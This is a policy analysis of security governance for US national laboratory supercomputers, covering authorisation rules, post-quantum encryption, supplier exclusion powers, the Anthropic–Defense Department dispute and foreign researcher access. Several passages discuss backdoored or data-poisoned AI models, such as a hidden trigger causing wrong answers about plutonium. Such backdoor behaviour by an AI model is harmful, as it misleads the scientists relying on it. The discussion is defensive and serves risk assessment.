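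The rules took effect on 4 July 2026 for new 20x certifications and will apply to most others from 1 January 2027. Applications for Class A opened on 3 August and for Classes B and C on 31 August, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). FedRAMP will stop accepting applications under the old system, Rev5, on 11 June 2027, but existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028. For the next two years, a laboratory may therefore have to compare services certified under different systems.

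### Commercial AI services in FedRAMP

AI companies got a faster route to authorization in August 2025, when GSA (2025) announced that FedRAMP would prioritize conversational AI services for everyday use by federal workers. To qualify, a service had to have demand from agencies, be on GSA's list of approved sellers, keep each customer's data separate and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. GSA dropped the requirement that an agency sponsor the service first, which had been an obstacle for companies without an established government customer.

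OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the priority list. According to FedRAMP, OpenAI planned to complete a low-level authorisation by early November 2025. At the end of December, GSA still expected the first three such authorisations to be completed in January 2026, according to its *AI in action* (2025), so OpenAI's authorisation was apparently delayed.

A low FedRAMP authorisation is adequate for summarising public documents but would be too weak for the export-controlled designs that Oak Ridge allows on Frontier and Lux under moderate controls. FedRAMP assesses the service around a model, such as its servers and logins, much more than the model itself. Its baselines omit the control on provenance, so an authorised chatbot could still have been trained on poisoned data.

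### DOE's policy on generative AI

Many of the models that laboratories use are open-weight models they download or models they train themselves. FedRAMP covers cloud services, so it does not apply to these. The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as Policy 203.1, lets an "equivalent rigorous security assessment" and a process for accepting the risk together replace a standard ATO. A security chief or authorising official must approve both.

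The policy does not define "equivalent" or "rigorous". One laboratory could only scan a model file for malware, while another could test the model for hidden triggers before and after quantising it, and both might believe they had complied. This flexibility is understandable because nobody yet has a reliable test for backdoors, but a short list of minimum checks would have helped officials who know little about AI.

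DOE approved the policy on 29 December 2025 and made an administrative change to it on 28 January 2026. Users are responsible for the accuracy of any AI output they rely on and must check it in proportion to the risk. They may enter only the kinds of data a tool is approved to handle. They must also document their data sources, especially when AI generates synthetic data. Output with legal or binding effect needs a label.

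DOE's chief AI officer must approve every "high-impact" use of AI, a category that OMB defines, even when DOE has already approved the same tool for something else. From 2 April 2026, DOE had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply with OMB's requirements. The chief AI officer can waive some of them, but has to report each waiver to OMB and publish a summary.

The policy exempts generative AI used for basic or applied research or as part of a national security system. It also leaves contractors under existing orders and laws. It therefore covers a model that helps DOE staff draft letters, but largely not one that helps chemists at Argonne write simulation code. DOE wanted to avoid slowing down experiments, and general security rules still apply to the chemists' computer. But the policy's AI-specific advice does not cover the work in which laboratories use the most unusual models.

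### Executive Order 14409 and frontier models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, allows the government to test the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, but does not require it to. An authorising official therefore cannot assume that a model has already been tested. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

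Developers can then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly bars using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models, so a company could decline to take part and still offer its model to a laboratory.

The test measures only how much damage someone could do with the model. An authorising official also needs to know whether the model's file is safe to open, whether the model has a backdoor and who will be able to read what users type.

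The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, without an outside check for mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres carry out independent assessments, while agencies keep the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP. This would take longer and cost more, but the results could be useful to a laboratory that lacks its own specialists, provided its officials have clearance to read them.

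### Separate rules for classified machines

NSA (2022) defines national security systems as networks that hold classified information or are critical to military and intelligence work. The Committee on National Security Systems, a body of officials from several agencies, sets the requirements for these systems, which include DOE's classified machines.

The steps of authorisation are much the same, and the committee draws on NIST's catalogue of controls. One difference is that, in the first step, the committee keeps separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability instead of applying the highest to everything. A classified machine that could safely be offline for a week might therefore need the strictest controls on secrecy but weaker ones on backup power.

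The head of NNSA oversees protection of the weapons laboratories' classified systems, while DOE's director of intelligence is the authorising official for the department's intelligence systems. Executive Order 14409 gave the committee 30 days to prioritise the defence of national security systems and let it decide how.

### The move to post-quantum encryption

The NSA decides which encryption these systems may use. Most current methods for agreeing on secret keys and signing software depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, but that a large enough quantum computer could. Post-quantum encryption uses different problems that should resist both kinds of computer.

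Nobody is known to have such a quantum computer, but waiting is risky because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*. This is a particular problem for weapons laboratories, whose designs may need to stay secret for decades.

In 2022, the NSA published a list of approved algorithms called CNSA 2.0. Conference slides by Stern (March 2026) list ML-KEM-1024 for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA-87 for digital signatures. CNSA 2.0 also includes two older designs, LMS and XMSS, for signing software and firmware. From 1 January 2027, new national security systems that agencies buy must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

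On 2 December 2026, 30 days before that date, NSA called for faster progress. It told owners and suppliers to list where they use public-key encryption, move to TLS 1.3 (the latest version of the main protocol for encrypting internet traffic), modernise the systems that issue digital certificates and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that NSA and two other agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption in use.

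The call came in the same week as Anthropic's discovery of a method that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the algorithms NSA wants everyone to adopt. The method does not break either algorithm in practice, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. In slides from March, Stern had anticipated no major changes to the list during the transition.

This makes it important to buy equipment whose encryption can change, though it does not justify staying with the old algorithms, which have a known weakness to quantum computers. A software update can replace some algorithms, but one that a manufacturer has built permanently into a chip, for instance to check firmware signatures as a server starts, may last as long as the chip. Los Alamos's planned weapons machine, Mission, is due for full deployment in 2027, but the project was already well under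 way by early 2026. The January rule may therefore not cover the purchase, but Los Alamos would do well to follow it anyway.

The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) describes a tension between NSA's urgent tone and a list of steps that begins with an inventory. Taking an inventory is slow, but a laboratory cannot replace encryption it does not know it has. DOE's laboratories should already have part of this inventory, because Order 205.1D called for a list of cryptographic systems in 2024.

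Other federal systems follow a different timetable. An executive order of June 2026 requires agencies to move their most valuable systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) does not apply to national security systems, so a laboratory with both open and classified machines has to plan for both sets of rules.

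### OpenAI's model on Venado

In 2025, Los Alamos put a commercial AI model on Venado, a supercomputer for classified work. Venado has 2,560 NVIDIA chips that combine a GPU with an ordinary processor, and 920 with processors only. Under an agreement announced that January, OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models for researchers at all three weapons laboratories, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*.

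Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* describes how OpenAI staff arrived in May with armed guards, carrying the model's weights in locked metal briefcases. The model was o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Vox says Venado moved to a classified network in August, but the laboratory was already describing the move in May. By 28 August, the model was running there, according to NNSA (2025). Planned work included studies of how plutonium ages.

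The announcements do not name the official who authorised the model or describe any tests. That official would have had to consider Order 205.1D and the committee's rules. FedRAMP did not apply, because the model ran on the laboratory's own machine. Policy 203.1 and Executive Order 14409 did not exist yet, and the policy would have exempted a national security system anyway.

Venado would have needed a new authorisation even without the model, because it moved from a network for open research to one for weapons work, where a leak could do far more harm. The model's weights also needed protection, since OpenAI had a strong commercial interest in keeping them private. Venado is on a closed system with no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI cannot see what weapons scientists type and an outside hacker cannot easily reach the weights, though an insider at the laboratory still might.

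As with a downloaded model, assessors could have checked the file's hash but not all of the model's training data. Isolation makes the unchecked data less dangerous, because a hidden backdoor would have no easy way to send secrets out. A backdoor could still cause the model to give a wrong answer about plutonium, so scientists would need to check important results by other means. The laboratories would also have to keep documents that one team gave the model out of its answers to any team without permission to see them.

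A private company, Triad National Security, runs Los Alamos, so a federal employee had to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI has released newer models since o3, and each replacement would bring new weights whose behaviour nobody at the laboratory had tested. Even after signing the original authorisation, the official has to decide whether such a change needs a new one. If every change does, scientists may be left with an old model, though one that assessors have examined.

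Withdrawing permission could also be difficult. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it". An official who found a serious problem a year later would have to take the model away from scientists at three laboratories. Earlier, the move to the classified network had cut off several open research projects.

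### Slow paperwork and clear responsibility

Critics of authorisation complain that it produces documents instead of security. FedRAMP's history gives them some support. If it can approve a low-impact service in five weeks, much of the year it used to take was probably unnecessary. Updating a security plan also takes staff time away from installing patches, and the plan may soon be wrong. In the spring of 2026, three serious Linux flaws became public in about two weeks, so an assessment from the month before would have missed all of them.

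The main defence of requiring a signature is that it makes a named official responsible for accepting the risk. At a national laboratory, the government owns the machine, a contractor runs it, other companies supply the parts and outside researchers bring the programs. Without a named official, each could assume that somebody else had accepted the risk. When attackers struck South Africa's Lengau supercomputer in May 2026, it had components that manufacturers no longer fully supported. A well-run authorisation process would have forced someone to record that beforehand and either pay for replacements or agree to carry on without them.

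That defence depends on officials being able to refuse permission. A refusal causes an immediate and visible loss of research, while the breach it prevents might never have happened anyway. The officials also work for the same part of DOE that wants the research done, so their signature can become a formality that creates extra work and false confidence.

The Venado case suggests that the process need not be slow when senior people want a result. About four months passed between the agreement and the delivery of the weights, and the model was running on a classified network by the end of August. The dates alone don't show whether the assessors were efficient or hurried.

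The complaint is strongest against the way officials gather evidence and much weaker against requiring their signature. FedRAMP's quarterly reports and machine-readable data should give officials more current information with less writing, and DOE could ask for similar reports and data on its own supercomputers. Software can check every hour whether a server has its patches, but it cannot decide whether a model with unknown training data should advise on nuclear weapons. Taking a few extra weeks to make that decision is probably justified.

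## How are suppliers vetted, and when are they excluded?

Laboratories investigate their suppliers as well as testing the equipment, because a server can pass every test on arrival and still depend for years on patches and spare parts from a company that is close to bankruptcy or controlled by a hostile government. US law also gives officials several ways to ban a supplier they consider too risky.

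### What buyers look for in a company

Buyers usually start with ownership, because a large shareholder may be able to appoint directors or demand confidential information. A foreign government can also have influence without owning shares, for instance through loans or a law that obliges companies to help its intelligence services. The location of factories and programmers matters because a government can put pressure on people in its own territory. Buyers also check how often intruders have got into the company's systems and how quickly it told its customers. Finally, they ask whom the supplier depends on, since two apparently independent companies may rely on the same factory.

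The Department of Energy described its own vetting method in a 2021 letter to contracting officers, the federal staff who sign contracts. A "rapid assessment" first scores the risk of a supplier or product. If the risk looks high, a "deep-dive" uses provenance checks and questionnaires based on NIST's controls to score the risk that remains. The assessments cover finances, cybersecurity, foreign interests, geopolitics and legal compliance. Contracting officers can use an equivalent programme instead.

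The letter covers the contractors that run the laboratories. DOE can require them to vet their own suppliers and can withhold consent for a subcontract. But DOE tells contracting officers not to use the vetting results as a criterion for comparing bids, because if one bidder had a chance to explain a risk, the others could complain of unequal treatment. Officers can instead use the results to decide whether a company is fit to hold a contract.

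DOE's standard clause lets the government use any information in its analysis, including secret intelligence, and visit the supplier's premises. If the government finds a problem, it and the supplier first look for a solution they can both accept. If they can't find one, the government may end the contract. Using intelligence makes sense when the suspected threat is a foreign spy service, but a supplier that cannot see the evidence will struggle to correct a mistake in it.

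### The risk that NNSA's earlier checks missed

In September 2026, James Wolff, NNSA's chief information officer, described a failure in supplier vetting. NNSA has traditionally relied on databases and a handful of companies to identify risky suppliers. *Nuclear agency's top IT official* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a small firm recently found an "incredible risk" that other checks had missed in a system provider. NNSA is ending its reliance on that provider, but Wolff said much of the rest of the government and the economy was still tied to the same risk.

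Wolff did not publicly name the provider or describe the risk, so outsiders cannot tell whether the earlier checks were careless or the problem was well hidden. The example suggests that an agency that buys the same databases as everyone else will miss the same risks. NNSA is now experimenting with AI for vetting. Wolff thinks this could lower costs, but he wants to keep human specialists involved.

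Wolff also complained that "industry has not done enough" on security and that too much of the risk falls on customers. He called it unacceptable for a company to stay silent about a breach until it is in the news. Supermicro's case gives his view some support, because the company needed three attempts to fix its firmware check and customers had to install each fix. But customers often choose products for speed or price, and a company that reports a breach within hours may get the facts wrong. A contract with a firm deadline for an initial report, which the supplier can later correct, would address the problem of silence but not that of insecure products.

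### Five powers to exclude a supplier

Most vetting ends with a fix or a decision to buy elsewhere. Exclusion is a formal ban. Five powers to exclude suppliers matter most to a national laboratory, and two of them come from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Notice to the supplier | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 | Telecommunications or video equipment from five named Chinese companies | Congress | None | No special route |
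| FASCSA order (41 U.S.C. 1323) | A council of federal agencies recommends a ban | Secretary of Defense, Secretary of Homeland Security or Director of National Intelligence, depending on the system | 30 days to respond to the recommendation | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
| An agency's own FASCSA power (41 U.S.C. 4713) | Risk that any person may sabotage or manipulate a product | Head of the agency, including the Secretary of Energy | 30 days to respond, which the agency can postpone in urgent cases | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
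| Nuclear authority (50 U.S.C. 2786) | Risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a nuclear weapons or national security system | Secretary of Energy or a delegate | Limited to what the exclusion requires | No court review |
| Defence authority (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a military national security system | Secretary of Defense | The statute requires none in advance | Ordinary federal courts |

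Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 bars US agencies from buying certain equipment made by Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. It also bars them from contracting with organisations that use the banned equipment in their own systems. A university that holds a laboratory contract may therefore have to check the security cameras on its campus. Huawei challenged the ban in court and lost in 2020.

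In September 2025, seven years after the act, the Director of National Intelligence published the first public FASCSA order, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity and data protection company. The order had taken effect on 11 July and has no end date, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Intelligence agencies may not buy Acronis products and must remove the ones they have, as Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) explains. Contractors must check for new orders at least every three months, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains and National Security*.

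The National Law Review notes that the order against Acronis gives no reason. Other customers cannot tell whether the problem was the company's ownership, its software or something else, or whether it affects them too. The order covers intelligence systems, which would include those at DOE but not an open machine such as Frontier. An order from the Secretary of Defense could reach further, to national security systems in other departments, such as El Capitan at DOE.

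Suppliers have the fewest rights under the nuclear authority, which covers weapons, their components and the systems used to design them, as well as national security systems in general. A 2021 change lets the Secretary of Energy bar a company from all DOE contracts related to such systems for up to two years. In its letter, the department calls any use of this power "tantamount to a national security finding" and recommends consulting its lawyers first. The secrecy protects intelligence sources but prevents judges from catching errors.

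### Chinese chips and AI models

US law restricts Chinese hardware more clearly than Chinese AI models. From December 2027, Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for 2023 will bar agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. CXMT and YMTC make memory, which supercomputers need in large amounts, so a laboratory planning a machine for 2028 has to ask its builder where both the memory and the processors come from.

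The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Defense Department to remove products of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek from its systems. The Republican chairs of two House committees went much further in a report on 20 November 2026, recommending barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the models' users, and warned that removing the models later would take years.

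The main argument against a ban is that the models are popular. Companies choose them because they work well, cost little and are easy to customise. A university group with a small budget has the same reasons to use them, and may be able to do more science with a free model than with a better one it has to pay for. Because the models are open, researchers can also study the weights, retrain the model and keep the exact version they used so that others can repeat their work.

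A laboratory can also run an open-weight model on its own computers. The developer then cannot change the model, switch it off or see what researchers type. This removes several of the risks of a chatbot hosted in China, but not the risk of a hidden backdoor. An American model could have a backdoor too, though the Chinese government has more power over Chinese developers and perhaps more reason to use that power against a US laboratory.

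The chairs' proposed ban therefore seems too broad for some uses but reasonable for others. A Chinese model that sorts published papers on an isolated node could do little damage, while one that writes code for a weapons programme, or acts as an agent with access to a terminal, could do a lot.

Most existing powers would be poorly suited to such a ban because they regulate purchases, and anyone can download an open-weight model for free. A FASCSA order requiring agencies to remove a model from their systems would probably work better than a rule about who may bid for a contract.

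### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that officials usually apply the supply chain risk label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. In March 2026, the Defense Department applied it to Anthropic, an American AI company.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to agree. The company refused on 26 February.

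On 27 February, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March, he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two of the laws in the table, the defence authority (Section 3252) and FASCSA (Section 4713). The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

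The department's reasons came mainly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He argued that Anthropic was seeking a veto over lawful military operations. He also cited its ability to alter a model's weights and safeguards, and its increasingly hostile public statements. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised concerns that the company might disable its software. More broadly, the department argued that the government should decide which lawful missions to carry out without having to ask a supplier.

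Anthropic replied that its limits were open, had been in its contracts for two years, and reflected what it thought Claude could do safely. It had offered to help the department move to another supplier. It said it could not see, change or shut down a model already running on the department's systems, and that the department tested each new version before using it. It argued that the designation was a punishment for its public criticism. The government later focused on the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a future version.

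### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress sends FASCSA cases to the D.C. Circuit, while challenges under the defence authority go to a district court. The district court in California blocked the measures on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA designation on 8 April. The D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

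Anthropic won the California case on 27 August. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the defence authority covers hidden sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement over contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, as the law requires. Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic on 4 March, a day after the designation, to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

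Lin accepted that the department could choose another AI supplier but objected to the wider penalties. The government conceded that it had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic.

The department won the other case on 25 September, by two votes to one. FASCSA refers to the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not matter, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the department could not be expected to use an old version forever. The majority also allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" without examining every possible use of Claude.

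Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read that word as requiring deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings are compatible on what the laws mean. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the defence authority, which is narrower than FASCSA. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on Anthropic's constitutional rights. Lin found that the company's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The D.C. Circuit also found that urgency justified acting before Anthropic could respond, but Lin did not.

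On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the FASCSA designation stands and the one under the defence authority does not.

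### What the dispute means for DOE laboratories

The dispute affected DOE almost immediately. On 2 March, NNSA told its teams to pause NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's models, and it issued stop-work orders to the company. It was following the President's instruction to all agencies, because the Defense Department had not yet issued its designation. In August, Lin ruled that several agencies, including DOE, had acted unlawfully in carrying out that instruction. Her ruling does not require any laboratory to use Claude, and DOE can still end a contract for lawful reasons.

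The D.C. Circuit's decision concerns the Defense Department and its contractors, so it does not stop a DOE laboratory from using Claude for its own research. A laboratory that also does work for the Defense Department might have to do that work without Claude.

The decision could matter more to DOE as a precedent. The Secretary of Energy has the same FASCSA power as Hegseth, and DOE's standard contract clause for that power refers to the risk that "a person" may manipulate a product. On the D.C. Circuit's reading, DOE could use the power against an AI company that refused its terms. The nuclear authority refers to "an adversary", much like the law that Lin interpreted, so FASCSA, which covers information technology in general, is now broader than the law written for nuclear weapons. But because courts cannot review decisions under the nuclear authority, DOE would largely decide for itself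 who counts as an adversary.

### Sabotage or refusal of terms?

For now, whether a supplier's refusal of terms counts as a "supply chain risk" therefore depends on which law an official uses. Under the defence authority, the term means sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Under FASCSA, it can include an open refusal if the supplier can change how its product works and the agency reasonably fears that the supplier will do so.

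Good arguments support the broader meaning. If a system stops working in the middle of an operation, the supplier's good intentions don't help the people relying on it. NIST's definition of supply chain risk also includes unintended harm. Customers cannot fully inspect an AI model and need new versions often, so they have to trust its developer more than they would trust a cable supplier. The Defense Department also argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not address the risk when Anthropic was a subcontractor, though Lin thought existing rules on subcontractors might.

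The main problem with the broader meaning is that it covers almost every AI developer, since they all train new versions and most have rules on how customers may use their products. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the department's loss of trust set Anthropic apart. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates more uncertainty for contractors. CCIA supported Anthropic in court, but a company deciding whether to sell to the government would reasonably share that concern.

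A broad definition could also make suppliers less honest. Wolff wants companies to tell their customers about problems sooner, but a developer that fears exclusion has a reason to keep quiet about what its model cannot do safely. A laboratory needs that information before it relies on the model.

A supplier's refusal to accept a buyer's terms is a sound reason to buy from someone else, and buyers should look for it when vetting suppliers. By itself, it is weak evidence that the supplier would secretly tamper with its product. A laboratory can reduce its dependence on a supplier without deciding whether it would. Before signing, the laboratory can settle the permitted uses and insist on advance notice of changes and the right to keep running a version it has tested. Los Alamos already has some of this protection with OpenAI's model on Venado because the weights are on the laboratory's own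 machine, but it would still need OpenAI's cooperation to get a newer model.

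## Who may use the machines?

Once a machine is running, its laboratory has to decide who gets an account. Most of the argument about access concerns foreign researchers doing unclassified work on open machines such as Frontier.

### From proposal to account

Suppose a materials scientist in Toronto, a Canadian citizen born in Shanghai, wants to run alloy simulations on Frontier. The scientist first submits a proposal, and reviewers judge whether the research is worthwhile and whether the software can make good use of such a large machine. If they approve the proposal, the scientist's university signs a user agreement with the laboratory.

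The laboratory then confirms the applicant's identity, collecting passport details, current citizenships and any other names the person has used. Specialists also check the export rules, because US law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Alloy simulations probably don't need a licence, but a project on rocket engines might.

Because the applicant isn't American, DOE's rules on foreign access apply too, even if the scientist only uses the machines remotely from Toronto.

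To use El Capitan, a weapons designer at Lawrence Livermore needs a security clearance, which generally requires US citizenship and an investigation into matters such as finances, criminal record and foreign contacts. Even with a clearance, the designer may see only the information that the job requires. The designer must also work inside a secure building, because nobody can log in to a classified machine from home.

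### DOE Order 142.3C

The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (Order 142.3C, 2026) sets the main rules for foreigners doing unclassified work. DOE approved it on 31 March 2026 to replace a 2021 version. It applies to everyone who is not a US citizen, including permanent residents.

The checks depend on the countries a person is connected to. The Department of Energy's (DOE) *Countries of Risk* lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus. The State Department keeps a list of state sponsors of terrorism. DOE also has a longer list of "sensitive" countries, which it treats as controlled information. Lawrence Berkeley employees may read that list on a shared drive but not download or email it, according to the lab's *Accessing the Sensitive Countries List*.

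Order 142.3C defines a "national" of a country of risk as anyone who was born there, holds its citizenship, or works for or represents an organisation based there. The scientist in Toronto therefore counts as a Chinese national. For research on a non-sensitive topic at an open facility such as Frontier's, the main requirements are:

| Applicant's connection | Main document | Background check | Longest approval |
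|---|---|---|---|
| Country on none of the lists | CV | None | Four years |
| Other sensitive country | CV | May finish after access begins | Two years |
| Country of risk | Detailed questionnaire | Must finish before access | Two years |
| State sponsor of terrorism | Detailed questionnaire | Must finish before access | Two years |

The questionnaire asks for ten years of work history, every publication and co-author, patents, and the journals for which the person has reviewed papers. It also asks about money from the government of a country of risk in the past seven years, any service in its military or intelligence agencies, and close relatives who work for that government.

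For the background check, DOE asks other US agencies whether they hold any information about the person. It recommends allowing 45 days. The period at Jefferson Lab, a DOE physics laboratory in Virginia, used to be seven days, according to *Updated DOE Requirements for Jefferson Lab Access by Certain Foreign Nationals* (Young, 2025). The check might identify a known intelligence officer, but it is much less likely to catch someone whom no agency has noticed.

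The head of DOE's local office can let the laboratory's director approve most requests, as long as whoever decides is a US citizen. If a counterintelligence officer objects, the disagreement can go up to one of DOE's under secretaries. An official whose job is to get research done therefore makes the final decision, which is also a weakness of the process for authorising computers.

A laboratory can end a user's approval early. If it learns something worrying about the user, it has 30 days to decide whether to suspend, revoke or continue access, so the user could keep an account for up to a month. If it suspends access, it has another 45 days to make a final decision.

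### The matrix of restricted technologies

Classification and export controls protect technologies that the government already regulates. The Department of Energy also uses a Science and Technology Risk Matrix to protect newer research that has no such controls but could help a competitor. The *S&T Risk Matrix* (2026), which took effect in April, covers six fields: quantum information, high-performance computing, AI, batteries, biotechnology and particle accelerators. It applies only to countries of risk.

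DOE restricts only some topics within these fields. Most work at Lawrence Berkeley is unrestricted, according to the lab's *Research Data Security*. Laboratories must tell DOE about completed work on a restricted topic before they publish it, as OSTI's *DOE O 241.1C Requirements and Guidance* explains.

A national of a country of risk who wants access to a restricted topic faces a longer review. DOE's local office must first agree to consider the request. The laboratory then explains in writing how the access would benefit the United States. DOE's intelligence office vets the person more thoroughly, senior programme officials give their views, and an under secretary decides.

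However, researchers who work under a user agreement at an Office of Science facility are exempt from this review. These facilities include the centres that run Frontier, Aurora and Perlmutter. The scientist in Toronto would therefore avoid the longer review, even though high-performance computing is one of the six fields. If Oak Ridge hired someone with the same background to work on a restricted AI topic, that person would need the review.

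This distinction makes some sense, because a user runs programs on a finished machine, while an employee may learn how to design the next one. But a user could also train an AI model on a restricted topic, and the exemption depends on the type of agreement rather than what the program does. The laboratory would have to rely on its export review and the reviewers of the original proposal to notice such work.

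### The ban at the weapons laboratories

Congress set a stricter rule for the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Since 15 April 2025, citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have needed a waiver to enter the laboratories' non-public areas. Ambrose (2024) reported the plan shortly before Congress voted on it. Under Order 142.3C, the rule also covers nuclear weapons factories and sites that support the navy's nuclear propulsion programme.

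The Secretary of Energy can waive the ban for an individual, and the head of NNSA can do so for that agency's sites, although the order calls the ban "absolute". Whoever grants the waiver must certify to Congress that the visit serves national security. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, Congress must receive at least 30 days' notice, the visitor may not receive classified or restricted data, and a background review must find no undisclosed military or intelligence ties.

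According to the same summary, the law exempts U.S. permanent residents, but DOE's order does not mention the exemption. A laboratory that followed only the order could therefore turn away a Chinese green card holder whom the law does not bar.

The ban depends on citizenship, so it would not apply to a Canadian born in Shanghai unless that person was acting as an agent of one of the four countries. But it applies regardless of research topic, so it could affect open machines at the same sites, such as Livermore's Tuolumne. Whether the ban covers remote logins is less clear, because the law restricts admission to a facility, while DOE's order bans "access", which elsewhere in the order includes remote use.

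The U.S. Congress' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025) is a bill that would extend the ban to every national laboratory and add Cuba to the list. The Secretary could waive the ban where the benefits to the United States outweighed the risks, according to CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit National Laboratories from admitting certain foreign nationals*. In August 2026, lawmakers were still proposing a ban at all 17 laboratories, according to РИА Новости's *СМИ* (2026), a Russian state news agency's summary of an American report.

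### Research security against open science

Supporters of tighter limits point to the number of Chinese researchers who have access. In a June 2026 letter to the Secretary of Energy, Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee cited DOE's figures for fiscal year 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2026). DOE counted about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals, 1,300 long-term research assignments and 2,100 employees. Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' shared facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. The senators described this as "systemic exposure" and asked whether DOE planned to cap the numbers.

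These figures show how many people had access, but not whether any of them misused it. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-45*, from February 2025, contains more direct evidence of harm. The committee's chairman said that China had used recruitment schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program to lure scientists home from American laboratories, and that former DOE researchers were now helping it develop hypersonic missiles. A chairman's opening remarks are weaker evidence than a court's findings, but the concern is reasonable.

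Much of this transfer may also be legal. A scientist who learns a technique at a national laboratory, publishes it and later takes a job in Beijing may not have broken any rules. For the US government, the result could be as bad as theft. Background checks are poorly suited to this problem because the scientist may have had no plan to leave when DOE approved their access.

Universities have argued for more freedom when researchers intend to publish. In 2017, DOE stopped requiring approval for foreigners doing publishable, DOE-funded research at universities, provided they did not use DOE sites. COGR, an association of research universities, thanked the department for this change in its *Letter to DOE* (2017). DOE revoked the exemption in December 2019, according to Berkeley Lab.

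Publication is a strong but incomplete argument for openness. There is little point in keeping someone out of a project whose results anyone can read, but people who work on the project also learn about failed attempts, unpublished software and practical tricks that never appear in a paper.

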